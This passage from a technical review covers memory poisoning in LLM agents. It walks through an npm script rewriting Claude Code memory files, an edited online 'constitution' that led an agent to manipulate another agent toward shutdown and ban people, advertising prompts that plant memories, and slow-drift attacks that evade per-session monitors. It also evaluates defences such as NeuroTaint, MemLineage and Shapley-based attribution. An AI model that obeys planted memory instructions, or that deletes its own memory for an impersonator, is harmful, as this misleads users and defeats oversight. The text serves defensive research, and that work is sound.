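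Small differences between these percentages mean little. Haiku's success rate on the private-key attack was 80 per cent in the single-session trials and 60 per cent in the first session of the longer ones, although the conditions were the same. Opus's apparent increase on the library attack, from 70 to 90 per cent, is the same size. The experiment also can't show whether always-loaded files are more dangerous than the others, because each attack used a different file.

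It also doesn't measure how a hostile instruction gets into such a file. Gadgil and colleagues report that their early attempts to make agents change these files through outside content rarely worked. This is compatible with the high storage rates in *Hidden in Memory*, because adding a fact through a memory tool is a much more routine action than rewriting a project's instructions, and the attacks on saved facts had been refined over many rounds.

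### A memory file that a package rewrote

An attacker who can get a program to edit an agent's memory files doesn't need to persuade the model. Idan Habler and Amy Chang, security researchers at Cisco, demonstrated this with Claude Code. Packages from npm, a widely used library service for JavaScript, can run a script during installation. In the demonstration, a user asked Claude Code to set up a project, and the agent offered to install the packages the project needed. Once the user approved, a script in one of the packages overwrote the agent's memory files.

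Claude Code kept these notes in files named MEMORY.md, and the version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines into the system prompt. The script also changed a setting that runs a command before every user request and adds the output to the context. A third change turned automatic memory back on each time the user started the program. The script's influence therefore reached every project and survived restarts, and clearing a single memory file would not have removed it.

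Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and the agent complied each time. The demonstration had no formal comparison, but the phrase was odd enough that chance is not a plausible explanation. When Cisco planted a different text, the agent advised storing a secret access key in a project's shared source code and gave no security warning.

The trace of the installation session would contain an approved command to install packages, but no decision by the model to save a memory. Studying Claude's weights could help explain why it followed text in the system prompt, but the harmful advice came from the package.

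Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic, which removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50. This gave the memories less authority over the model but did not stop other programs from changing them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls the change the right fix for the attack path the team found, but warns that other tools may place the same trust in stored context. Help Net Security's interview with Habler, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), calls the method MemoryTrap.

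### An unchanged link to a changing document

A memory entry that links to an outside document can also gain new content without anyone editing the store. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents misbehave on a private Discord server. One researcher persuaded Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on GitHub, where the researcher could still edit it.

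The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which Ash was supposed to try to get other agents to shut down. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash followed the new rules and sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it.

Ash's memory contains a saved link, and an agent that follows it reads whatever text is at that address at the time. Someone can edit that text without changing the memory, so comparing copies of the memory file from before and after the edit would show no difference. Even an accurate record of when and why Ash saved the link would not show who added the holidays.

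This also complicates the usual test of a cross-episode path. An experimenter has to restore both the agent's memory and the document before repeating the request, because otherwise the agent may read a different version of the document. A log of the later session might contain the text that Ash read, if it kept the results of tool calls, but it would not necessarily show who wrote it.

The case is better evidence that this route works than of how large its effect is. Shapira and colleagues did not repeat the exercise with an unedited document, and a reminder or request in the current conversation prompted the harmful actions. Still, Ash's behaviour followed details in the edited document, such as the holiday and the list of people to ban. Ash also shared the link with other agents unprompted. The same outsider could then have influenced the later sessions of any agent that saved it, and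 one edit could have reached all of those agents.

### What step-by-step checks miss

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. In an article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff, the colleague names four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in a later interaction.

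A backdoor can pass a check because the stored instruction does nothing until the right request arrives. Slow drift defeats checks that compare each session only with the previous one. If such a monitor raises an alarm when some measure of behaviour moves by more than 10 points, an attack that moves it by 3 points per session can move it by 60 points over twenty sessions without setting off the alarm. Comparing each session with the original state would catch this drift after four sessions.

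The researchers also found that some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took effect. A team that stopped testing as soon as the warning signs faded could therefore miss these attacks. The attacks were simulated, and the article does not give detection or success rates, so it supports testing over longer periods but does not show how many real attacks a particular check would miss.

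Information that fails to reach a later session can also matter. In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, Ash recognised that a researcher was using its owner's display name and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to its earlier suspicions. There it accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files on request. Explaining this failure fully requires looking at both conversations, because Ash did not carry the evidence from the first into the second.

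Even when the harm is obvious, an investigator may misdiagnose its cause, because a model that follows a false memory can produce the same bad action as a model with a fault in its training. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), which studies memory poisoning in multi-agent systems, reports that its attack systematically led forensic analysis to the wrong root cause. The result was extremely unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻²²), but it comes from the paper's own experiment and does not show how often real investigators would make this mistake.

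### Attempts outside the laboratory

The clearest evidence of everyday use comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and legal services. Free tools made the buttons easy to add to a website.

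This method puts the company's words into a message that the assistant receives as the user's own. A trace of that session would make it look as if the user had asked for the memory. A trace of the later session, in which the assistant recommends the company, might show the saved preference but not the button that produced it.

*The Misattribution Gap* cites these findings as proof that the threat is already operational. The findings do show what the companies tried to do, but Microsoft counted prompts and did not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. It noted that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Microsoft also invented its example of an executive who spends millions on a planted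 recommendation.

There is also some evidence of more hostile use. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a campaign that distributed malicious skills through ClawHub, a registry of skills for agents. The skills altered agents' SOUL.md and MEMORY.md files so that the attack would persist. The campaign resembles the Cisco demonstration more than the advertising, because the attackers targeted files that can affect many later sessions.

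These reports show that businesses and criminals have tried to plant memories, but not that successful attacks are common. Few cases have been confirmed, though others may have gone unnoticed, since a biased recommendation may look like ordinary advice and arrive weeks after the click that caused it. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This can remove a planted entry, but the list doesn't show which earlier answers that entry influenced.

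## Carrying source labels through memory from one session to the next

Microsoft advises users to review an assistant's saved memories, but a user who does so can see the text of each memory and usually not its source. In information-flow tracking, a technique from computer security, software labels content by its source when the content arrives and passes the label on to anything an agent or program derives from it. Before an action that could do harm, such as making a payment or sending an email, the software checks the labels on the content the action is based on.

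Ding and colleagues and Wang and colleagues noted in their 2026 surveys that agent memory has mostly lacked source labels, so an auditor can examine only an entry's text. A tracker installed later cannot label the entries already in the store unless someone kept the traces of the sessions that wrote them.

### Why labels spread

In an ordinary program, a tracker can pass labels on by fixed rules. If the program adds two numbers and one came from an untrusted web form, the tracker labels the sum as untrusted too. But a language model can translate a sentence, merge it with others, or follow it as an instruction without repeating any of its words, so a tracker cannot directly determine which parts of the context an output depends on.

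The cautious rule is to give each output the labels of everything in the context window. This misses no source in the context, but the labels spread quickly. Suppose that 5 per cent of the entries in a store come from web pages, and that consolidation replaces the whole store with summaries, each based on eight random entries. After one round, 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent, of the summaries carry the web label, and after a second, 96 per cent do. A rule against payments based on web content would then block nearly every payment that relied on memory.

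A label under this rule records only that a source could have influenced an entry. It takes an experiment to find out whether it did. The designers of the systems below try to keep the labels useful by guessing which sources mattered or by limiting which actions a label can block.

### A confidential forecast, three days later

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses Mem0, an open-source memory system. On day 1, the agent reads a confidential forecast that puts revenue from "Project Atlas" at $84.6 million, and saves the forecast as a note. On day 4, in a new session, a user asks for an operations report. The agent retrieves the note and writes that Atlas revenue should reach $84.6 million.

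Suppose a tracker keeps its labels only in the session's working state. On day 1 it correctly marks the forecast as confidential, but it discards the mark when the session ends. On day 4 the note comes back as an ordinary search result, and the tracker can't connect it with the document. According to Cai and colleagues, this happens with FIDES, an earlier system that checks labels while an agent plans its tool calls.

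The model's weights could not make up for the lost label, because the model could have received exactly the same tokens on day 4 if the user had typed the same forecast into memory.

Cai and colleagues' own tool, NeuroTaint, saves the labels in a metadata field next to the stored note, along with a graph that links each tool call to the sources of the material it used. When the agent retrieves the note on day 4, NeuroTaint restores the label and can compare the report with the original document.

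### How NeuroTaint looks for influence

NeuroTaint starts with the simplest test. It adds a random code to each source as it arrives, and if the code appears in the agent's output, the agent must have copied the text. If not, the tool looks for shared wording, then compares embeddings to catch paraphrases. It compares the whole source first and then short pieces of it, so that it doesn't miss a paraphrase of one sentence in a long web page.

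A source can also change what an agent does even if the agent copies none of the source's words. For example, a web page might persuade an agent to send its results to an outside address. When NeuroTaint finds no matching text, it gives a second model the agent's history and asks whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral. This resembles counterfactual replay, but the second model only predicts what the agent would have done.

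Cai and colleagues tested the tool on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, with agents running on gpt-4.1-mini. In half of the scenarios, an untrusted source was supposed to influence a sensitive action.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Other influence | 170 | 159 | 103 |
| No influence, but source and output share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
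| No influence, and the model could know the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Other scenarios with no influence | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint found far more of the influence that crossed sessions and raised 16 false alarms in 200 clean scenarios, compared with 106 for FIDES. But it flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the output shared only a topic. This is a serious weakness for a memory auditor, because an agent retrieves notes that resemble the request, so they will usually share a topic with whatever it writes next. Cai and colleagues required a closer match for text from memory, which should help, though 14 scenarios are too few to tell how much.

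False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where few actions depend on untrusted text. If NeuroTaint kept the same error rates and one action in a hundred depended on a labeled source, only about one alert in ten would be correct. The false-alarm rate may also be higher in practice than in the tests. The paper mentions that "safe-control policies" used a stricter similarity threshold. If these were the scenarios the researchers knew to be clean, the choice of threshold relied on information that would not be available in ordinary use.

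The correct answers came from the design of each scenario, which two of the researchers reviewed. Nobody re-ran the agents without the source to check that it had made a difference. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 55 per cent of the influence, down from 94 per cent. The researchers suggest that the stronger model often stopped the attack before it reached the sensitive action. In those runs the source may not have had its intended effect, so NeuroTaint may have been right to report no influence in some of the cases counted as misses.

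NeuroTaint analyzes sessions after they finish, so it can't stop harmful actions, and its false alarms waste a reviewer's time without blocking useful ones.

### Signed entries with a list of parents

Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *Memlineage* that someone who can write to the store could also change NeuroTaint's labels. Their system, MemLineage, makes the label part of the entry, and the writer signs the whole entry with a secret key, so the signature no longer matches if anyone later changes the label. A tamper-evident log also records every entry, and deleting one adds a record of the deletion instead of erasing the original.

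A valid signature proves who wrote an entry, but not what the writer based it on. If an agent summarises a hostile web page, it signs the summary with its own key, so the signature is valid even though the source is hostile. Each entry in MemLineage therefore also lists its parents, the earlier entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how strongly it influenced the new entry.

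Trust levels run from 0 for fully trusted content to 3 for outside content, so a higher number means less trust. The level of a new entry c is

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

where w(p, c) is the weight of parent p and τ is a threshold. The least trusted parent above the threshold decides the result. Before a sensitive action, MemLineage checks the levels of the entries that support it and can refuse the action or ask the user.

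The simplest method is to give every retrieved entry a weight of 1, which is equivalent to the cautious rule. Alternatively, a second model can score each parent's influence. This would slow the spread of labels, but the scores may fall as a text moves further from its source. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the first summary has a weight of 0.9 and each further rewriting multiplies the weight by 0.7, so the fifth link has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the outside label survives four rewritings and disappears at the fifth.

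Ouyang and Hou treat an entry with no parent above the threshold as fully trusted. After the fifth rewriting, text from a web page is therefore trusted as much as an instruction from the user. An incomplete list of parents can have the same effect. The software takes the results of the latest memory search as the parents of the next entry, so it would apparently omit an entry from an earlier search, even if that entry's text was still in the context window.

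A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on an entry without parents. It closed this gap in the researchers' tests, but it also blocked one of their four legitimate workflows, in which the agent was supposed to send an email that the user had requested in a saved instruction.

### Paying a bill while an untrusted note is open

How often source labels lead to legitimate actions being blocked depends heavily on what the final check covers. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a genuine bill, and the context window also contains a note from an unknown website. If the check blocks sensitive actions whenever the context contains untrusted text, the agent can't pay the bill. Ouyang and Hou tested this rule on 13 legitimate actions, including bank transfers and emails, in similarly mixed contexts, and it blocked all of them.

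MemLineage can instead check each important detail of an action separately. For a payment, it accepts the recipient and amount from a trusted bill but not from a website. If the agent proposes a recipient from the website, MemLineage replaces it with the one on the bill. If no trusted source gives a recipient, MemLineage refuses the payment. With this check, 9 of the 13 actions went through, and none used a value supplied by the attacker.

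These figures come from scripted tests with no language model, as does the finding that MemLineage allowed all four legitimate workflows under its default settings. The scripts supplied the entries, the attacks and the influence weights, so the tests show that the software follows its rules but don't measure how often a real model would assign the wrong parents.

Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking tasks with a live model they had deliberately made easy to manipulate. Refusing the attacker's payments left two of the six user tasks complete, the same number as with no defence. Replacing the attacker's values with trusted bill details raised this to four. But those details came from the benchmark's answers, and a real product would need a reliable source for them, such as invoices authenticated by the bank.

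Signatures also protect an entry only while the key stays secret. The installation script in Cisco's demonstration ran with the user's own permissions, so a similar script might be able to read the key and sign any entry. Ouyang and Hou's threat model excludes attackers who can read the keys or alter the software on the machine.

### A web page's suggestion becomes the user's habit

Consolidation can change who an instruction appears to come from. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, give the example of a web page containing an instruction for agents to resume workflow PM-A011 when setting up monitors in future. The model that consolidates the session stores this as a "user workflow memory". In a later session, the website's instruction looks like the user's standing preference, and the agent may act on it without asking.

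The researchers call this memory provenance laundering. They measured it in six open models with at most 14 billion parameters each, using a memory-writing prompt that did not mention keeping track of sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel, 96 to 100 per cent of the memories made from hostile content presented that content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed.

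Losing the source often had no immediate effect. The agent running Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smaller models, lost the source in 99 per cent of cases but took the harmful action in only 8 per cent. A test that counted harmful actions would have missed most of the mislabeled memories, and a later request could still lead the agent to act on them.

Asking the model to mention the source in the memory's text wasn't enough to prevent harmful actions. In one set of invented scenarios, agents with such memories still took the harmful action in 97 per cent of cases. A phrase like "according to a website" is only more text for the model to process, and an attacker can just as easily write "confirmed by the user".

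### Limiting what a memory can justify

Xu and colleagues therefore have the surrounding software, which they call a firewall, record the source separately from the text. It ranks sources from unknown, through outside content, trusted tools and the user's history, up to explicit user confirmation and the system itself. A source's rank is its authority, and each claim in a memory can have no more authority than its weakest source:

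authority(claim) ≤ min { authority(s) : s is a source that supports the claim }

Only a recorded confirmation from the user for the same target and the same kind of action can raise this limit, so summarising never does.

When the agent proposes an action, the firewall matches details such as the account, file or web address to the memories that contain them. If several memories match, the firewall uses the trust level of the least trusted one. Outside content can support reading or searching, and the user's history can support opening a saved workflow. The agent needs the user's confirmation to send, delete or buy anything, or to change a password. In the example, the agent could still look up PM-A011 and tell the user about it, but it could not buy anything based on the website's content alone.

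The firewall gives the lowest rank to any memory without a recorded source, while MemLineage by default gives full trust to an entry without known parents. Missing source records are therefore less dangerous with the firewall, but they cause more legitimate actions to fail. With all records intact, every legitimate action in the main tests succeeded. When the researchers removed the source information from 20 per cent of records, the success rate fell to 81 per cent.

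Retrieval failures also caused legitimate actions to fail. When the store held 20 irrelevant memories and the agent retrieved 10 memories per task, only 79 per cent of legitimate actions succeeded, because the search often missed the user's confirmation. Success rose to 99 per cent when the agent retrieved 20.

The perfect score is limited evidence because each of the main comparisons included only 5 to 24 legitimate actions, all of which came with the confirmation that the firewall checks for. The tests do not show how often ordinary users would have to confirm an action, or how soon they would start approving requests without reading them.

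MemLineage and the firewall check actions, so a false memory can still influence what an assistant tells the user. For example, a planted memory can lead an assistant to recommend a credit card or brand of drink without calling a sensitive tool. Both systems are designed to let untrusted memories inform answers, because excluding them would make memory much less useful.

A label also records how text arrived, which may not reveal who wrote it. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put a company's words into the user's message. MemLineage trusts user messages, so it would presumably trust the resulting memory too. The firewall would probably treat it as user history, which is not enough to authorize a purchase. Labels should work better for the online "constitution" that Ash followed, because software that labeled web content would mark the document as outside text each time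 Ash opened it, even if the saved link looked harmless.

### Trusted sources, false memory

A memory can also be wrong when all its sources are trusted. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examines a conversation in which a user called Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy. Elsewhere, the conversation describes her social network as supportive. The stored memory states that she is actively building the academy and that her network supports this effort. Every source label could be correct, but the memory presents a hope as a fact and includes an unsupported connection between her network and the academy.

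Liu and Zhao ask whether the whole interaction history up to the time of writing supports what the agent stored. Their method, DerivAudit, breaks a memory into claims, including claims about timing, cause and certainty, and requires evidence for each. They applied it to 400 unedited memories from two collections of long conversations. They first checked each memory against the passages cited by the model that wrote it, then against those passages plus up to 12 more from earlier in the history.

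The cited passages alone did not fully support 42.5 per cent of memories in one collection and 51 per cent in the other. The wider search found the missing support for about 60 per cent of these, so many of these memories were sound but poorly cited. Roughly a fifth of all the memories still lacked support, though some of those may also be sound, because the search covered only part of the history.

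These results point to a risk for any system that relies on the writing model to list its sources. When a citation is missing, a fact-checker may reject a true memory, and a label tracker will trust the memory too much if the missing source is untrusted. Liu and Zhao didn't measure how many of the missing sources were untrusted, so we don't know how large the second problem is.

The researchers then asked three models to decide which memories an agent should store. Of the 391 memories with a clear verdict, 313 had support and 78 did not. In the table, "rescued" memories are those whose support appeared only in the wider search. Each cell gives three figures, for the cited passages alone, the wider evidence, and the wider evidence with a claim-by-claim check.

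| Model making the decision | Unsupported memories accepted | Rescued memories accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 85% / 81% / 77% | 82% / 94% / 93% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67% / 77% / 59% | 58% / 96% / 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% / 90% / 89% | 86% / 98% / 97% |

Wider evidence helped all three models keep the rescued memories, although Qwen's acceptance of sound memories overall stayed at about 90 per cent. All three still accepted most of the unsupported memories, and wider evidence alone led Gemma and Llama to accept more of them. Liu and Zhao think several true facts can make a false combination of them look plausible. In a controlled test with the facts scattered across a conversation, Qwen caught only about one false combination in ten.

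Asking for more checks could also make models reject sound memories. When the researchers added four more claims known to be true, Gemma's acceptance rate for sound memories fell from 93 to 3 per cent and Llama's from 97 to 36 per cent, while Qwen's barely changed. Models supplied most of the study's reference verdicts, although human reviewers agreed with 96 per cent of a sample.

Repeated consolidation made the memories less accurate. When Gemma first extracted memories, 8 per cent had the wrong timing and 16 per cent recorded plans or possibilities as facts. By the fourth round of rewriting, these figures were 70 and 78 per cent. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so the rewriting may not explain the whole increase. A source label kept through all four rounds could still be correct, but a reviewer would need the original passage to see what had changed in the memory. MemLineage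 stores a fingerprint of the source, which can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot be used to recover the text if no copy was kept.

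## Measuring which stored entry caused an action

Source labels and logs can show where a note came from and that an agent read it. An analyst has to remove the note and rerun the episode to find out whether the note changed what the agent did.

### Removing one note

Consider again the coding agent that shipped a release without running its integration tests. Score an episode 1 if the agent runs the tests and 0 if it skips them, and let v(S) be the average score when the agent's context contains the set of entries S. If M is everything the agent read from memory, the leave-one-out effect of entry i is

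d(i) = v(M) − v(M without i).

A negative effect means that the entry made the agent more likely to skip the tests.

The formula uses averages because the same context can lead to different actions. Suppose the agent skips the tests in 50 per cent of episodes with a note and 40 per cent without it. If the analyst runs each version 50 times, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, as large as the effect. With 400 runs each, it falls to about 3.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish the effect from chance.

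Tests need repeated runs even when the model's random sampling is switched off. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model always choose the most probable token and fixed the random seed. When they repeated a test of 134 tasks, up to 6 per cent of the outcomes still changed, because tiny numerical differences in the graphics processors decided near-ties between tokens.

An analyst can start with less work by testing the whole memory at once. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes an experiment that split each run when the harness first replaced the agent's context. One copy continued with its own memory files, one with blank files and one with files from a different task. Blank files lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and files from another task lowered it by 11.5. The saved content clearly affected the success rate, but this test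 can't show which entry was responsible.

Removing a note can also mean two things. The analyst can hide it from the context and leave the other retrieved entries in place, which measures how its text affected the model. Or the analyst can delete it from the store and run the search again, which measures what a clean-up would achieve. The search would then replace the note with the next most similar entry, which may well be another copy of the same advice.

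### Two notes with the same advice

Suppose the agent reads two notes, "skip integration tests" and "release checklist: no integration run needed", and either is enough to make it skip the tests. If the analyst removes only one note, the agent still skips the tests because of the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives both notes an effect of zero, although the agent would have run the tests if it had read neither.

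The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, avoids this by testing each entry in different company. For K entries it is

ψ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of entries that excludes i, and |S| is the number of entries in S. Imagine shuffling all K entries and adding them to the context one at a time. The fraction is the probability that exactly the entries in S come before i, so ψ(i) is the average change in score when i arrives. The values of all the entries add up to v(M) − v(no entries).

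Two notes, A and B, have only two possible orders. In either order, the first note lowers the score from 1 to 0 and the second changes nothing. Each note's average effect is therefore −½, so each is assigned half the harm.

The Shapley value can mislead in a different way if the agent skips the tests only when it reads both notes.

| Notes in the context | Score if either note is enough | Score if both are needed |
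|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each note | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each note | −½ | −½ |

Each note has the same Shapley value whether either note alone is enough to cause the harm or both are needed, but deleting one note prevents the harm only when both are needed. The Shapley value divides up the harm without predicting what a deletion will do. The interaction, v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), distinguishes the two cases, since it is +1 when either note is enough and −1 when both are needed.

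*MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for redundant notes. It allows other entries to affect the score, and assumes that the score drops by a fixed amount Δ whenever the context contains A, B or both. Each note then has a leave-one-out effect of zero and a Shapley value of −Δ/2. The Shapley value is −Δ/2 because, when the entries are added in random order, the drop happens only when the first of the two notes arrives, and each note is first in half of the orders. With r interchangeable notes, each is first in 1/r of the orders, so its value is −Δ/r.

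Yang and colleagues point out that the converse doesn't hold. An entry with a leave-one-out effect of zero may have no effect at all, rather than a hidden harmful effect.

### Finding and hiding the harmful entries

MeClear, the system the paper introduces, looks for harmful memories among those an agent has just retrieved. It freezes the retrieved set so that later searches can't change it, and calculates each entry's leave-one-out effect as a rough guide. It then estimates Shapley values from 16 random orders of the entries and marks any entry whose value is below −0.05 as a suspect.

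Next, MeClear hides the most suspect entry and runs the task again, then hides the two most suspect, and so on. It keeps the smallest removal that gives the largest improvement, if the agent then answers correctly. If no removal works, it leaves the context unchanged. It never deletes anything from the store, because an entry that harms one task may help with another.

The researchers tested this on questions about ten long conversations, with Kimi-k2.6 as the agent and another model as the judge. They planted false memories and confirmed by experiment how each one caused a wrong answer. The table shows how often each method restored the correct answer.

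| Cause of the wrong answer | Cases | Leave-one-out | MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false memory | 375 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Two false memories, either one enough | 285 | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Two false memories, both needed | 85 | about 92% | 91.8% |
| All cases | 745 | 56.8% | 82.3% |

The paper doesn't state the leave-one-out figure for the third row, but the other figures imply it. As the theory predicts, leave-one-out works about as well as MeClear unless the false memories are redundant, in which case it nearly always fails.

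The advantage seems to come more from testing entries in combination than from using the Shapley value. ContextCite, an older method that also tests combinations, restored 81.5 per cent of answers, too close to MeClear's rate to tell which method is better. ProxySPEX, another such method, restored fewer (77.3 per cent) but more often identified exactly the planted memories, in 54 per cent of cases compared with 47 per cent.

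These rates don't show how common redundant memories are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the test cases from the 15 per cent of their proposed injections that had the effects they required. MeClear also needs a way to tell whether an answer is right. An investigator working backwards from a release with skipped tests knows which action was wrong, but an assistant answering a new question usually has nothing to check its answer against.

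An attacker could exploit the formula −Δ/r by saving more copies. If five interchangeable memories together lower the average score by 0.2, each has a value of −0.04, which is above MeClear's cut-off of −0.05. Grouping near-identical entries before measuring them would prevent this.

The paper bounds the error from sampling orders, but the bound is too loose to help here. For five entries and 16 orders, it guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that every estimate is within about 0.8 of the exact value. The results with planted memories are better evidence for using 16 orders. MeClear ranked 86 per cent of the planted memories as the most harmful with 16 orders, up from 68 per cent with four.

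Testing every combination of entries avoids sampling error but soon requires too many runs. Five entries have 32 possible subsets, and twenty have more than a million. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value to rate stored rules for solving problems, with one run per subset. The result is exact only if every subset is run. The method counts any missing subset as a failure, which can distort a rule's value.

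### What an entry adds to a particular context

The Shapley value averages over all the company an entry might keep. MemCredit, Guo and colleagues' method, keeps the contexts separate and measures what entry i adds to a given set S:

Δ(i | S) = V(S with i) − V(S).

Here V is the agent's expected score from a given point in a task. In the example with redundant notes, A has an effect of −1 in an empty context and 0 when B is already there. The redundancy is visible from these two values but not from their average, −½. Leave-one-out is the special case in which S contains every other entry.

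The researchers took these measurements in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds, cleans or heats objects by typing commands. They restored the simulation to the same state twice, once giving the agent a particular memory and once withholding it. An action scored +1 if it completed the task, −1 if it was impossible or repeated an earlier failure, and 0 otherwise.

In 86.9 per cent of 1,041 comparisons, the memory made no difference to the score. The average effect was 0.176 just after a failure and 0.029 at other times. A memory's similarity to the current situation was almost uncorrelated with its effect (−0.011). An investigator who assumes the top search result caused an action could therefore easily pick the wrong entry.

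The 86.9 per cent figure probably overstates how often a memory had no effect. If a memory made the agent open a drawer instead of a cupboard, both actions could score 0, and the comparison would record no effect. The score also covered only the next step, so it missed delayed consequences. The researchers acknowledge that removing one memory from the full set, as they did here, hides redundancy.

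Running such comparisons during every task would be too slow, so Guo and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict their results. Its predictions correlated only weakly with the measured effects (0.220). Even so, with room for 500 tokens of memory, the agent completed 86.57 per cent of 134 new tasks using memories selected from these predictions, compared with 65.67 per cent using memories selected by BM25, a standard keyword search. A predictor this weak can improve an average over many tasks, but it would be poor evidence about one incident, so an investigator should run the actual comparison.

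### What a retrieval log can't settle

Many operators cannot re-run old episodes, but they do have logs of what the agent retrieved and whether it succeeded. With enough episodes, statistical analysis of these logs might seem able to replace the experiment.

Suppose an agent retrieved notes A and B together in 100 episodes and neither note in another 100. It succeeded in 40 per cent of the episodes with the notes and 90 per cent of those without. If the episodes were otherwise alike, the notes together lowered success by 50 percentage points. Either note could be responsible for the whole drop, or A could have lowered success by 80 points while B raised it by 30. More episodes of the same kind, however many, would make the 50-point estimate more precise but would not separate the effects of A and B.

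Most systems retrieve the same number of memories, k, for every request. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, shows that this design prevents logs from determining any memory's value. In the simplest model, the expected success rate is a baseline plus the values of the k retrieved memories. If k is 2, raising every memory's value by 0.1 and lowering the baseline by 0.2 leaves every predicted success rate unchanged, so logs cannot be used to distinguish the two sets of values.

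Behnam's main theorem is that if every episode retrieves exactly k memories, the log cannot determine any memory's value, however many episodes it contains. This also holds for models in which memories interact. The paper's example has four memories and six episodes, one for each possible pair. The six results determine only the differences between the four values, so an analyst could learn that A is worse than B without learning whether either is worse than retrieving no memory. In the simplest model, adding one episode with a single memory and another with three would determine all four values.

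When Behnam checked 14 standard memory benchmarks in 55 configurations, the logs didn't determine the value of any single memory. One reason was the fixed retrieval size. The other was that twelve of the benchmarks give each question, document or conversation its own store, so few episodes test the same memory.

To separate the effects of memories that appear together, operators can change what the agent retrieves. They can share one store across requests, vary the number of memories retrieved, and sometimes retrieve one member of a pair without the other. If two memories still always appear together, operators can estimate their combined effect.

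Varying the number of memories retrieved isn't enough to determine their values if the search always takes the top of the same list, because each larger set then contains the smaller ones. In a test with 2,971 memories from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each need several pieces of evidence, retrieving three, five or eight memories with a standard search made it possible to determine the values of only 0.1 per cent. Behnam's method, LEDGER, gives about 40 per cent of the places in the retrieved set to relevant memories that the agent has seldom retrieved. This raised the share to 79.7 per cent but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On LoCoMo, the set of conversations also used to test MeClear, LEDGER raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

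Even when the log determines a value, that value is an average over many requests, so it doesn't establish what a memory did in one release. LEDGER's error margins also assume that the remaining variation in success averages out to zero, whichever memories the agent retrieved. If the agent retrieves one memory mostly for difficult questions, this assumption fails and the memory looks harmful. An analyst who can restore the release episode and run it with only note A avoids these problems.

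### When one note comes from another

So far, the analyst has changed only what the final episode read. But suppose note B exists because an earlier agent read note A. On day 1, an agent finds the test server down and writes A. On day 8, a second agent reads A and copies its advice into a release checklist, note B. On day 22, a third agent reads both notes and skips the tests.

Deleting entry A on day 22 changes nothing, because entry B contains the same advice. But if the first agent had never written A, the second would probably not have written B either, and the third would have run the tests. The effect of reading A therefore differs from the effect of writing it.

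In the notation used earlier, M₂ is the store when the second episode starts and M₃ the store when the third one starts. With the requests held fixed, the two effects are

effect of A at reading = average score from M₃ − average score from M₃ without A,

effect of writing A = average score when episodes 2 and 3 run from M₂ − average score when they run from M₂ without A.

An example with invented numbers shows how much they can differ. Suppose the second agent writes B with probability 0.8 if it reads A, and with probability 0.1 if A doesn't exist, because it might run into the dead server itself. The third agent skips the tests if it reads either note. Its score is always 0 with A in the store, but would average 0.9 if nobody had written A.

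| Measure for note A | Result |
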